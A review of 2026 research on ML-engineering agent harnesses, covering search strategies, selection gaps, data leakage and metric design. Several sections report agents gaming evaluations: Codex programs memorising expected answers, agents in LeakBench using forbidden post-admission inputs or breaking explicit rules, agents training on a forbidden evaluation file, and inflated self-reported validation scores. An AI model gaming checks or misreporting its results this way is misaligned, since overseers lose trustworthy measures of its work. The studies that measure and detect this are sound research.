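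In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), Claude and OpenAI's Codex developed programs to process recordings of Quran recitation. In the first experiment, the report on failed cases included the expected answers, so the agents could have memorised them. The second experiment removed those answers, kept some data hidden and told both agents that memorising would not help. Lower scores are better.

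| Run | Attempts | Error on the data that guided the search | Error on hidden data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 12 | 0.044 | 0.080 |
| Claude 2 | 7 | 0.098 | 0.153 |
| Claude 3 | 8 | 0.066 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 8 | 0.045 | 0.588 |

In the second Codex run, 0.5 of the 0.588 comes from one part of the metric, which concerns when the program should abstain. The remaining 0.088 is close to the result of the first Codex run. A single bad rule that never affected results on the visible data could have caused most of the difference, so the overfitting may be less extreme than it looks.

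The first Codex run had by far the lowest error on the visible data, but that error was too low by 0.079. Choosing the run on that basis would still have been only 0.007 worse than choosing the best of the five runs.

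## Autumn 2026: one long coding session against search harnesses

By the summer of 2026, several harnesses with elaborate search structures had reported medal rates on MLE-bench far above those of 2025. On October 1, Brilliantov and colleagues at EPFL and Apple published a comparison of four of these harnesses with a single long coding session. All of them used the same language model and hardware and had 24 hours. None of the harnesses did significantly better than the session, except when the language model was weak.

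### A graph that shares findings between branches

In an ordinary tree search, a script inherits only from its parent, so a useful discovery in one branch may never reach the others. MLEvolve, which appeared in June 2026, keeps the tree but lets the model read scripts from other branches. When several attempts in a row fail to improve a branch, the model reviews that branch's recent history. Later in the run, it also reviews the best scripts from other branches. If the whole search stalls, the model combines ideas from several branches and starts a new one.

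Early in a run, MLEvolve uses UCT to decide where to work. It gradually switches to picking from a short list of the best scripts from all branches, with probabilities proportional to 1/rank. From a list of five, it would pick the best one 44% of the time. The reward for UCT is −1 for a failed script, 1 for a working one, and 2 for one that sets a new best score in its branch, so the metric's scale doesn't matter, as in ML-Master. A false perfect score blocks the top reward only within its own branch, but the faulty script would also rank first on the short list, and MLEvolve would submit it at the end.

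With Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 hours on an H200, *MLEvolve* reports medals in 65.3% of runs across all 75 tasks. The next best system in its comparison reached 63.1%, but with a different model and 24 hours. When the developers replaced the graph search with ordinary MCTS, the medal rate on Lite fell from 81.8% to 68.2%, and removing the memory of earlier attempts caused the same drop. These rates correspond to medals in 18 and 15 of Lite's 22 competitions, which suggests one run per version. If runs vary as much as in Toledo and colleagues' experiments with o3, a difference of three competitions is about 1.4 standard errors.

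### A tree of hypotheses

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Arbor, a harness organised around ideas instead of scripts. Each node holds a hypothesis about what would improve the program, a link to the code that tests it, the result and a written lesson. A long-running coordinator agent proposes hypotheses, and short-lived agents test them in separate copies of the code. The coordinator then condenses the lessons from related tests into one lesson for that line of work. In the phone company example, three failed attempts to improve the neural network might become the lesson that 8,000 rows are too few for it.

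With Claude Opus 4.6, Arbor won medals in 18 of the 22 Lite competitions. It won 14 when all hypotheses were in one flat list, and 12 when it kept the tree but stopped passing lessons upward. The written lessons seem to have mattered at least as much as the tree, although these figures also look like single runs. With GPT-5.5, Arbor's medal rate was 86.4%, compared with 68.2% for OpenAI's Codex using the same model.

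Jin and colleagues also gave Arbor, Codex and Claude Code six research tasks, each with development data to guide the work and test data for the final score. Arbor had the best test result on all six. But Arbor adopts a new program as its base only if the program also improves on the test data, so its final program has the best test score of all those it checked, a form of oracle selection. Codex and Claude Code had no such check.

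The effect of this advantage depends on the size of the test set. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Code had the highest development score (75.0%, against 72.2% for Arbor), but Arbor did better on the test tasks (77.4% against 71.7%). Jin and colleagues take this as evidence of overfitting, but the difference is three tasks out of 53, and Arbor had used those 53 tasks to choose its program. The evidence is stronger on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, where Arbor scored 67.7% on 300 test questions and Claude Code scored 53.3% with the same model. Arbor could check at most about 20 candidates, and picking the luckiest of 20 equally good ones would add about 5 points, so most of the lead is probably real.

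### When to exploit under a small budget

A search limited to tens or hundreds of evaluations has to decide early which branches to develop further. Fang and Wang (2026), in *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search*, argue that ordinary MCTS does this badly because, when scores are close together, it starts many branches and develops few of them.

Their method, ExTS, exaggerates the differences between good scores. It rescales all scores in a run to lie between 0 and 1, and then turns a rescaled score r into the reward

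φ(r) = (e^(r/T) − 1) / (e^(1/T) − 1).

Suppose the scores in a run range from 0.80 to 0.84. A script with 0.83 then has r = 0.75, and its reward is 0.54 if T is 0.5, or 0.36 if T is 0.25. The best script always gets a reward of 1, so a lower T makes the search concentrate more on the highest-scoring scripts.

ExTS also reduces the value of branches whose revisions often fail. At each node, it estimates the value of a possible new revision by sampling from the rewards already earned below that node. It starts the new revision only if this estimate is higher than the values of the existing revisions. It revises programs in the bottom quarter by score at most once.

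Fang and Wang used the same settings on five tasks and compared ExTS with a method designed for each.

| Task | Task-specific method | ExTS |
|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts for HotpotQA questions | 58.6% | 64.9% |
| Writing prompts for fact-checking (HoVeR) | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| Hard programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 17.1% | 19.1% |
| Working out molecular structures from spectra | 89.8% | 91.0% |
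| Designing workflows for reading questions (DROP) | 87.9 | 91.0 |

The average relative gain was 5.5%, mostly from HotpotQA and the programming problems. About three-quarters of the revisions on HotpotQA failed, and weakening the penalty for failures lowered the score there by 7.8 points, more than any other change did. On the programming problems, ordinary MCTS reached 18.1%, so half of the gain came from MCTS itself. On DROP, extending the longest chain of revisions scored 89.3, also better than the task-specific method.

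Fang and Wang advise raising T when the validation score predicts the final metric poorly, because the search might otherwise favor candidates based on score differences that are only noise. They tested budgets of 16 to 128 evaluations on most tasks, and none of the tasks required hours of model training.

### Chat replies, coding sessions and four search strategies

The matched study tested the parts of a harness one at a time in a single codebase. Every run used one 80 GB A100 GPU, and most used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download).

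Brilliantov and colleagues first compared chat replies with coding sessions, each limited to six hours. In the chat version, the harness runs the model's script and returns any errors to the model until the script produces a valid submission. In a coding session, the model explores the data and tests its ideas on a small scale before one full training run. It also saves a description of its design and a validation score.

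Moving from chat to coding sessions had the largest effect in the study. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, the two strongest models, improved greatly, and even the much smaller Gemma 4 31B did better. The preview versions of DeepSeek V4 gained almost nothing, but the final versions improved clearly. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest the two differ because DeepSeek gave the final versions much more training in coding sessions.

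They then ran coding sessions one after another for 24 hours on 29 of the 30 tasks in their subset. Four strategies determined which earlier solution, if any, the next session would start from:

- Chain always continues from the latest solution.
- Greedy continues from the solution with the best validation score.
- UCB1 balances scores against the number of times the agent has already revised each solution.
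- Best-of-N starts every session from scratch.

For UCB1, the value of a solution is

rank + 0.75 · √(ln(V + 1) / (c + 1)),

where rank runs from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best, V is the number of solutions, and c is the number of direct revisions the solution has had. A solution also gets credit for the best score among its descendants. With five solutions, the best one has a value of 1.71 if it has already had one unsuccessful revision, while the second best has 1.75 if it has had none. UCB1 would therefore turn to the second best.

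No pair of strategies differed significantly in percentile rank or medal rate. The largest difference in percentile rank was UCB1's lead of 2.7 points over Best-of-N, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 6.6. A lead of five or six points would also be consistent with the data, so this doesn't show that the strategies are equally good. Each session can take up to six hours, so a 24-hour run may contain only a few, and the strategies can't differ much when there are few solutions to choose from.

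### Malena: one session that directs itself

Brilliantov and colleagues then removed the outer search. In Malena, their simplest agent, the model works in one coding session for the full 24 hours and chooses what to try, what to keep and when to start again. If the model stops early, the harness sends it a message giving the time remaining and asking it to continue. Malena has extra tools for registering submissions with their validation scores, checking the time and hardware, and running jobs in the background.

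The next table shows Malena's lead over each strategy on the same 29 tasks, with 95% intervals.

| Compared with | Lead in medal rate, in points | Lead in percentile rank |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 11.9 (5.6 to 18.6) | 5.1 (1.3 to 9.0) |
| Chain | 7.7 (1.1 to 14.8) | 4.6 (1.0 to 8.4) |
| Greedy | 6.6 (0.5 to 12.8) | 3.1 (−0.4 to 6.7) |
| UCB1 | 6.6 (0.4 to 12.9) | 2.4 (−1.1 to 5.9) |

Malena had a significantly higher medal rate than every strategy, but its leads over greedy and UCB1 were only just significant. The confidence intervals come from resampling each task's runs, and most 24-hour methods had only three or four runs per task. Resampling so few runs makes an interval about 13% to 18% too narrow. After correcting for this, the intervals for Malena's leads over greedy and UCB1 would include zero, but its lead over Best-of-N would remain clear.

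Small additions to Malena changed its results as much as changing the search strategy did. When the harness sent four short reminders of the elapsed time, the medal rate fell from 59.4% to 48.9%. In a smaller test on 14 tasks, none of the extra instructions or tools, including a set of eight short guides to common machine-learning strategies, significantly improved the results.

### Where Best-of-N lost its points

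The selection gaps explain much of Malena's lead. The table gives average percentile ranks on the 29 tasks.

| Method | Chosen by validation score | Chosen by test score | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Malena | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |

With oracle selection, Best-of-N, UCB1 and Malena were within 0.3 points of each other. Malena's 5.1-point lead over Best-of-N therefore came almost entirely from submitting the right program rather than finding better ones. Chain's selection gap was nearly as small as Malena's, but its best programs were worse.

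Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that validation scores in Best-of-N are not comparable across sessions. Each independent session designs its own validation split, whereas a single session usually keeps one split for all its programs. If this explanation is right, the gap should grow with the number of different validation methods rather than the number of submissions, but they did not test this.

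Luck could produce the same pattern. Programs from independent sessions probably differ more in their mistakes than successive versions of one program do, so their scores contain more independent noise, and the best test score among them depends more on luck. Best-of-N would then have the largest gap even if every session used the same split.

Three remedies, tested on Best-of-N with 12 hours per run, help to separate these explanations.

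| Version of Best-of-N | Chosen by validation score | Chosen by test score | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict validation guidelines in the prompt | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Hidden validation | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| Shared baseline | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

For the shared baseline, a first session built a simple pipeline with a careful validation split, and every later session started from its files. The gap fell by more than half, but the best available program was 4.7 points worse, so the submitted programs did not improve. Sharing the code may also have made the programs more alike, and smaller differences between them would shrink the gap even if the scores were no more comparable.

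With hidden validation, every session had the same hidden rows, as in AIRA2. The gap was still 4.5 points (interval 2.4 to 5.9), similar to AIRA2's own, though it should have nearly disappeared if different splits had caused most of it. Ordinary noise and luck may therefore explain more of the gap than the hypothesis suggests. Hidden validation also reduced the training data, and its gap is not clearly different from the unchanged version's.

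Running several sessions at once made selection harder too. On the 14 tasks, three parallel Malena sessions raised the percentile rank under oracle selection from 69.3 to 71.8, but the submitted program's rank rose only from 66.5 to 67.8. When the sessions could send each other messages, the submitted program's rank dropped to 58.9, and the gap between it and the oracle-selected rank grew to 9.7 points. Both setups used three sessions, so the number of separately designed splits can't explain the increase in the gap.

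### Malena against the published harnesses

Brilliantov and colleagues then compared Malena with MLEvolve, Arbor and two other harnesses on all 30 tasks, after repairing the four faulty ones.

AiScientist, from *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), has no search tree. One agent decides what to do next, can hand work to subagents, and records its code and experiments in shared files. Removing the shared files lowered its medal rate on Lite by 31.8 points, or seven competitions. The other harness, from *ScienceFlow* (2026), runs workers in separate workspaces and has them exchange results between stages. *ScienceFlow* reports medals in 70.2% of runs on the full benchmark.

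| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | not tested |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | not tested | 20.0% | 22.2% | not tested |

Malena's most favourable result in the study came with GLM 5.2, where it won medals in 62.5% of runs, compared with 47.1% for the best outside harness. With Kimi K3, Malena and Arbor had the same medal rate, although Malena's average percentile rank was 4.3 points higher. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor was ahead, but not significantly.

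With Gemma 4 31B, MLEvolve had an average percentile rank of 42.9, compared with 32.4 for Malena. This difference is significant, but the difference in medals is not. In the Gome paper's ten-model comparison, tree search was also ahead only with the weakest models. A weak model may need a harness to make it try several approaches and repair its failures, which a strong model does without prompting.

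Poor selection substantially lowered MLEvolve's medal rate. With Kimi K3, oracle selection would have raised it from 50.0% to 63.3%, close to Malena's 65.6% under the same rule. MLEvolve had therefore found medal-winning programs nearly as often as Malena, but it often submitted other programs. With GLM 5.2, oracle selection would have given MLEvolve 50.0% and Malena 65.0%, so MLEvolve's search was also worse.

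High reasoning effort may have held MLEvolve back. Brilliantov and colleagues normally ran each model at its maximum effort, which makes it write longer private reasoning before it answers. On ten tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, lowering the effort to medium raised MLEvolve's average number of scripts per run from 18.5 to 62.8 and its medal rate from 0% to 25%. They used medium effort for MLEvolve with that model but the maximum with the other three models. They considered the problem specific to DeepSeek V4 Flash, but report no similar test with GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3.

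They also fixed faults that stopped MLEvolve and ScienceFlow from working with GLM 5.2, and tried other settings for ScienceFlow and Arbor without finding a reliable improvement. Even so, ScienceFlow's 24.4% is far below the 70.2% its developers reported. The 30 tasks are harder on average than the full set, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

The second benchmark, NatureBench, removes the selection problem because agents can check their score as often as they like and the best one counts. The agents try to beat published results from Nature and related journals. With GLM 5.2, Malena beat the published result on 21.7% of the 40 tasks, AiScientist on 17.5% and MLEvolve on 10.8%. With Kimi K3, the figures were 26.7%, 27.1% and 11.7%. Malena thus had no clear lead over AiScientist when neither had to choose a final submission. MLEvolve checked its score half as often as the other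 two, which may have lowered its result.

### How the session searches, and what it costs

To study how the agents worked, Brilliantov and colleagues also used GLM 5.2 to label the techniques in saved versions of their code on ten tasks. Malena usually builds one general pipeline and then improves its parts. In a separate example, a task to identify whales from photographs, it settled on a two-step method within its first 17 saved versions. A neural network turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and the program then looked for the most similar known whales. Malena kept this structure for the other 63 versions while changing the network, the image size and the rule for recognising a new whale.

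Reusing the pipeline saves time and usually keeps the validation method the same. Malena also used techniques that were rare among the other agents, so keeping one pipeline did not restrict it to standard ones. It worked more on combining models towards the end of a run. These observations fit the idea that a capable model can organise its own search, but they don't show that doing so caused the higher medal rate.

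On a task about finding the words that express a tweet's sentiment, Malena made two changes at once, and the validation score rose from 0.7199 to 0.7212. Before registering the new program, it compared scores on the five cross-validation folds, and four had improved. This comparison gave it more information than the average score alone, but not enough to tell which change had helped.

With GLM 5.2, language-model usage cost an estimated $12.12 for a Malena run, compared with $1.95 for AiScientist. Malena costs more because its single long session sends its growing history back to the model at every step. Renting the GPU for 24 hours adds $24 to $85 to either run, so Malena's total cost is about 12% to 39% higher.

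Long histories can also exceed a model's context window. Brilliantov and colleagues cut Malena's window from a million tokens to 64,000 on ten difficult tasks, which forced it to summarise its history about ten times per run. The medal rate fell from 57.5% to 50.0%, although the intervals overlap widely.

The study tested only open-weight models, which excluded the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most comparisons of individual components used GLM 5.2, the model with which Malena had its largest lead. Many tasks are old Kaggle competitions whose solutions the models may have seen in training, though a comparison of Malena's code with 1,350 public solutions found no sign of copying.

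### Why evolution helped in AIRA2

In AIRA2, evolution beat independent attempts by 7.8 percentile points after 24 hours, and its lead then grew. In the matched study, UCB1 beat Best-of-N by only 2.7 points, and that lead disappeared with oracle selection. The results may not conflict, because both estimates are imprecise. AIRA2 also ran eight workers at once for three days, so it had many more programs to build on. Best-of-N in the matched study started strongly and then slowed, so a longer run might have left it further behind.

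Malena also builds on its earlier programs, so its success doesn't contradict AIRA2's evidence that doing so helps. AIRA2 did not test one long session, and the matched study did not include AIRA2, so it is still unclear whether a population of programs would help a strong model that had the same GPUs and could organise its own work.

### How well current models choose experiments

Malena depends on the model's ability to decide what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this ability separately from coding. The model under test describes experiments and reads the results, while a fixed agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs the code. The benchmark has eight unpublished AI research tasks, each limited to 40 hours on one H100 GPU. The model receives validation scores during the run but is graded on a hidden test score.

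Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline. If a model needs 20 GPU hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their results after the full 40 hours improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months.

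They also had Claude Opus 4.8 do the whole job in one session. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it only chose the experiments, a difference well within the margin of error. The single session cost about half as much in model usage. This agrees with the matched study's finding that dividing the work between agents adds little.

In another test, on four tasks, the models got no validation data or scores and only a vague description of the metric. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06, though with so few tasks neither drop is statistically significant. Both models built their own validation sets in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly took them from its training data, and the scores often predicted test results poorly. The agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiment did well with one bit of feedback per attempt, but that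 feedback came from a reliable validation set.

Models were still worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Opus 4.8 was slightly more likely to act on noise in the validation score when it did the whole job in one session.

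## October and November 2026: faults that a better score can hide

A program's validation score can rise for the wrong reason if validation answers leak into the model's inputs, or if the metric leaves out something the user cares about. Any policy that searches by score will then favour that program. More validation data makes scores less noisy, and a better search policy wastes fewer attempts, but neither fixes these faults.

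### A leak in two lines of code

Suppose the phone company's table also lists the shop where each customer signed up. There are 2,000 shops with five labelled customers each, and the shop has nothing to do with whether a customer leaves. The agent replaces each shop's name with the share of its customers who left, a common technique called target encoding.

```
table["shop_rate"] = table.groupby("shop")["left"].transform("mean")
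train, valid = split(table)
```

The first line averages the answers of all 10,000 customers before the second line sets the validation customers aside. Each validation customer's own answer therefore makes up a fifth of their `shop_rate`.

If 20% of customers leave, the expected rate is (1 + 4 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.36 for a customer who left and (0 + 4 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.16 for one who stayed. This difference gives the column a validation AUROC of 0.80 on its own, as high as that of the agent's first script, although the column has no predictive value for new customers. With c customers per shop, the difference is 1/c. The column's AUROC would be 0.92 with two customers per shop and 0.60 with 50.

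The training rows have the same fault, so the model learns to rely on the column. Assuming the real and leaked signals are independent and roughly normal, the boosted trees' validation AUROC would rise from 0.83 to about 0.90. Their AUROC on the test customers, whose answers are not in the averages, would fall to about 0.75.

Four times as many customers from four times as many shops would halve the standard error of the 0.90 but bring it no closer to the true value. Nothing crashes, so the log looks normal. Tracing the `left` column through the code shows that the average is computed before the split. The correct procedure is to split first, compute the averages from training rows only, and leave each training customer's own answer out of the average used for that customer. Hidden labels, as in AIRA2, would also expose this leak.

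### Which leaks matter most

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured this effect with a column of random categories, each covering about five rows. The experiment compared a leaky pipeline with a correct one on the same splits, using eight datasets and three types of model. It also tested four other mistakes.

| Mistake | Average change in AUROC, in points |
|---|---|
| Target averages computed before the split | +2.42 |
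| Columns chosen before the split by their link to the answer | +1.93 |
| A fifth of the test rows copied into the training data | +1.52 |
| Columns rescaled before the split | −0.01 |
| Gaps filled with medians before the split | −0.11 |

The first three mistakes expose held-out answers, while the last two expose only held-out inputs and had no clear effect. A reviewer who treats every step before the split as equally serious will therefore flag many steps that do little harm.

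The target averages added less than the 7 points in the phone company example, partly because five of the eight datasets had a correct AUROC above 0.95, which left little room to rise. On a survey about extramarital affairs, where the correct AUROC was 0.70, the averages added 9.8 points.

People make these mistakes too. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a public dataset on phone customers who cancel their service, cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that catalogued 294 papers with leakage across 17 fields.

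### Agents that choose invalid inputs

An input can also leak if it only becomes available after the model has to make its prediction. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents build models that predict deaths in hospital from synthetic patient records. The records included length of stay and procedures, which a hospital doesn't know at admission.

When the instructions asked only for the highest AUROC, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra each used such an input in all ten runs. When the instructions said to predict at admission, neither did in any of ten runs. Claude Fable 5.1 avoided these inputs under both instructions, but only in a small chat-based test. A simple program that had no language model and kept adding whichever column most improved the validation score also chose the invalid inputs. The main fault was therefore that the instructions gave an incomplete objective,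 and adding one sentence fixed it for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra. In August, two older models broke the explicit rule, DeepSeek V3 in nine of ten runs and GPT-4o in four, although the full logs of those runs are missing.

On records of 430,731 real admissions, invalid inputs raised AUROC by only 0.07, which could pass for ordinary progress. They raised AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, by 0.38. AUPRC reflects how well a model picks out rare cases, and only 2% of these patients died. Optimising AUPRC instead did not solve the problem, because the simple program still chose the same invalid inputs.

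Bao and colleagues detect these leaks by tracing each input back to its source columns. An input fails if the agent declares no sources for it or if any source doesn't exist by the time of prediction. A filter based on column names caught the leak in all ten runs, but in none after the researchers gave the columns misleading names. Tracing still caught it every time. Tracing also made no errors on 90 constructed cases. But it relies on the agent to declare sources correctly and doesn't cover leaks in the agent's own preprocessing code, so it could miss `shop_rate`.

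### Splits that make the agent's own score too high

A bad data split can inflate a score even when every input is valid. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) asked agents running on four Claude models to predict returns on futures contracts over the next 20 trading days. Each agent designed its own validation and reported the rank correlation between its predictions and the outcomes. The researchers then calculated the same correlation on later data.

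Typical true scores were between 0.10 and 0.14. Of the 162 valid runs that reported a validation score, 39 had a validation score more than 0.2 above the true score. Eighteen of these runs used Sonnet 5.5, 16 used Haiku 4.5, five used Opus 5.5 and none used Fable 5.1.

The main cause was validation on randomly chosen days. The 20-day returns for neighbouring days share 19 days, so training on Monday and Wednesday reveals most of Tuesday's return. Of the 28 runs that validated on random days, 26 reported scores more than 0.2 too high. Apart from three Haiku runs, the 115 runs that validated on a later period reported roughly accurate scores, with a median error of −0.009.

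Since the agents chose their own splits, this is a correlation, and weaker models might choose bad splits and also exaggerate for other reasons. But the split is very likely the cause, because the overlap explains the error and the error almost disappeared when a prompt prescribed a sound split. On that prompt, no claim was more than 0.049 too high.

A link between leakage and reported accuracy would be much weaker evidence without the true scores. It would show that high accuracy is not evidence of a sound pipeline, but not how much of the accuracy was false, since agents might leak more often on easy tasks or when they build stronger models. Sharma's design avoids this problem by changing only the leak.

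Faults can also be more common in runs that score worse. In *BuySideFlow* (2026), a benchmark of investment research tasks, agents may use only information that was available on a given date. Auditors found violations of this rule in 345 of 520 runs with a wrong answer (66.3%), but also in 193 of 380 with a correct one (50.8%). When the benchmark's developers altered single events in the data, 113 of the 193 pipelines behind those correct answers gave a materially wrong result or crashed.

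Breaking a rule sometimes produces a better model, so ranking agents by hidden test score can favour those that broke it. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), agents that trained on the labelled evaluation file, which the rules forbade, scored 0.786 to 0.829 on hidden data, compared with 0.770 for the best run that followed the rules. The file was useful for training because it came from the same year as the hidden data.

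### Who checks the code?

Some faults are easy to find with a script. In the first experiment of *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Codex's average error was 0.007 and Claude's was 0.078, so Codex looked about ten times better. But a script that counted six-digit strings found between 19 and 41 verse numbers in each Codex program, most of them memorised answers, and none in Claude's programs.

Other faults can be found only by someone or something that understands the code. Gome's acceptance check uses a language model for this, and *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested three language models on the task. All three flagged each of five runs known to have gamed their evaluation, and none flagged any of 40 other runs. With only five gamed runs, the true detection rate could still be about 50%. Open gaming is probably also easier to spot than a subtle mistake, such as computing an average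 one line too early.

### When the metric misses what users want

A sound pipeline can still optimise the wrong metric. In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) describe two campaigns in which agents improved search models at Meta. The main model ranks the searches suggested when someone taps the search bar, before they type anything.

In the first campaign, the agents maximised the AUPRC of predicted clicks. This rewarded them for predicting obvious clicks, where a user was heading straight for a particular destination. The improvements did not reliably carry over to real use. Engineers diagnosed the problem and replaced the objective.

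The new objective uses normalised entropy (NE), which is a model's log loss divided by the log loss of always predicting the average rate. Lower is better. The formula is

objective = 0.3 × NE of clicks + 0.7 × NE of downstream engagement,

where downstream engagement means what users do after the click. To set the weights, Li and colleagues compared offline scores with online results from earlier experiments. Better predictions of downstream engagement had matched online improvements more closely than better predictions of clicks, so they gave downstream engagement more weight. Suppose a change lowers the click error by 0.002 but raises the downstream error by 0.001. A click metric would favour it, but the new objective gets worse by 0.0001. Li and colleagues do not give the number of earlier experiments or a method for arriving at exactly 0.3 and 0.7, so this calibration looks more like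 an informed judgement than a statistical fit.

In the second campaign, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 completed 1,097 experiments in 31 days and accepted 325 changes. In each round they trained about seven candidates alongside a "variance probe", a run that shows how much results vary by chance. They accepted a candidate if it beat the probe by at least 0.0005.

That threshold is lenient because Li and colleagues set it to the average difference between earlier probes. If such differences follow a normal distribution, a change with no effect would pass about 21% of the time, so 1,097 useless changes would produce about 230 acceptances. Many of the 325 accepted changes may therefore have done nothing, and Li and colleagues treat the acceptances only as search decisions. But the objective fell from 0.661 to 0.639 overall, a drop of about 45 times the threshold, which is much too large to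 be noise of this kind.

### Why 29.6% and 15.6% are not comparable

The second campaign accepted 29.6% of its experiments, while the first accepted 10 of 64, or 15.6%, on the same search model. This difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the agents had got better at proposing changes. The campaigns used different metrics and budgets, and the second also ran candidates in parallel and gave the agents better-organised notes on past failures. Li and colleagues say that this is not a controlled comparison.

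The baseline matters just as much. In *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026), a study of agents that improve recommender systems, 560 of 636 experiments (88%) beat the existing business model. Beating that model is easier than beating the best version found so far.

The fall in malformed code edits from 33.8% to 0.8% is better evidence that the system improved, because it does not depend on the metric. Li and colleagues conclude that the design of the loop matters more than the model, but they tested only one model.

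### What the online test showed

In an A/B test lasting over a week, the agents' final model increased search volume by 0.23% relative to the existing model, with a 95% interval from 0.08% to 0.38%. This is much stronger evidence than the offline score because it measures what users did. Downstream engagement, which had 70% of the weight in the objective, moved in the right direction, but Li and colleagues give no figure for it.

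The online effect may have been modest partly because some offline gains hardly changed the ranking. The two largest gains came from reducing and then removing label smoothing for downstream engagement, although the second change also gave that task more weight in training. Label smoothing trains a model towards slightly softened answers. Removing it can lower normalised entropy by bringing the predicted probabilities closer to the true rates, without changing the order of the suggestions much.

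The new model also made the page appear more slowly. The objective did not include speed, so it did not penalize the agents for slowing the page down, and engineers had to decide whether the trade-off was worthwhile. The A/B test also cannot show how much the new weights contributed, because Li and colleagues did not repeat the second campaign with the old metric.

### When pass marks hide differences between agents

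Benchmarks have a similar problem when they reduce a detailed result to a pass or a fail. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) rescored published runs to see how much detail this hides. They grouped the top ten agents on each benchmark into tiers, starting a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the leader of the current tier.

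Their graded score gives credit for beating the reference, such as a human expert's result. For a positive quantity J, such as a speed-up, it is

s = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. If the baseline is 1 and the expert's speed-up is 2, then a speed-up of 2 scores 1, 4 scores 2, and 8 or more scores 3. A pass mark set at the expert's level would treat all three as equal. For Kaggle metrics, which often have no natural zero, Dong and colleagues use a version without logarithms.

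| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers with pass/fail | Tiers with graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster algorithms) | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software, seven models) | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |

On ALE-Bench, the pass mark was the median human's result, and five models passed 39 of the 40 contests. Raising the mark to the contest winner's result split the top ten of the newer models into two tiers, but 89% of the older models then scored zero on every contest.

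MLE-bench is an exception because medals separate its top ten into four tiers, while the graded score separates them into only three. Few runs beat the gold-medal reference, so grading performance above it adds little information, and extreme values in some Kaggle metrics add noise. These results give no reason to replace medals when ranking the current leaders on the full benchmark.

Medals can still hide differences on individual tasks. In one competition described in *MLE-World* (2026), to recognise cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams share a perfect AUROC of 1. An agent that scores 0.99996 beats 87.7% of entries but wins no medal. More than half of the gold medals in the study came from a single task. Search policies differed in percentile rank even on tasks where none of them won a medal. *MLE-World* therefore bases its conclusions on percentile rank, although small score changes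 can shift it a lot on crowded leaderboards. For example, in a task that converts written English into its spoken form, raising accuracy from 0.964 to 0.990 moves a submission from the 6th percentile to the 47th.
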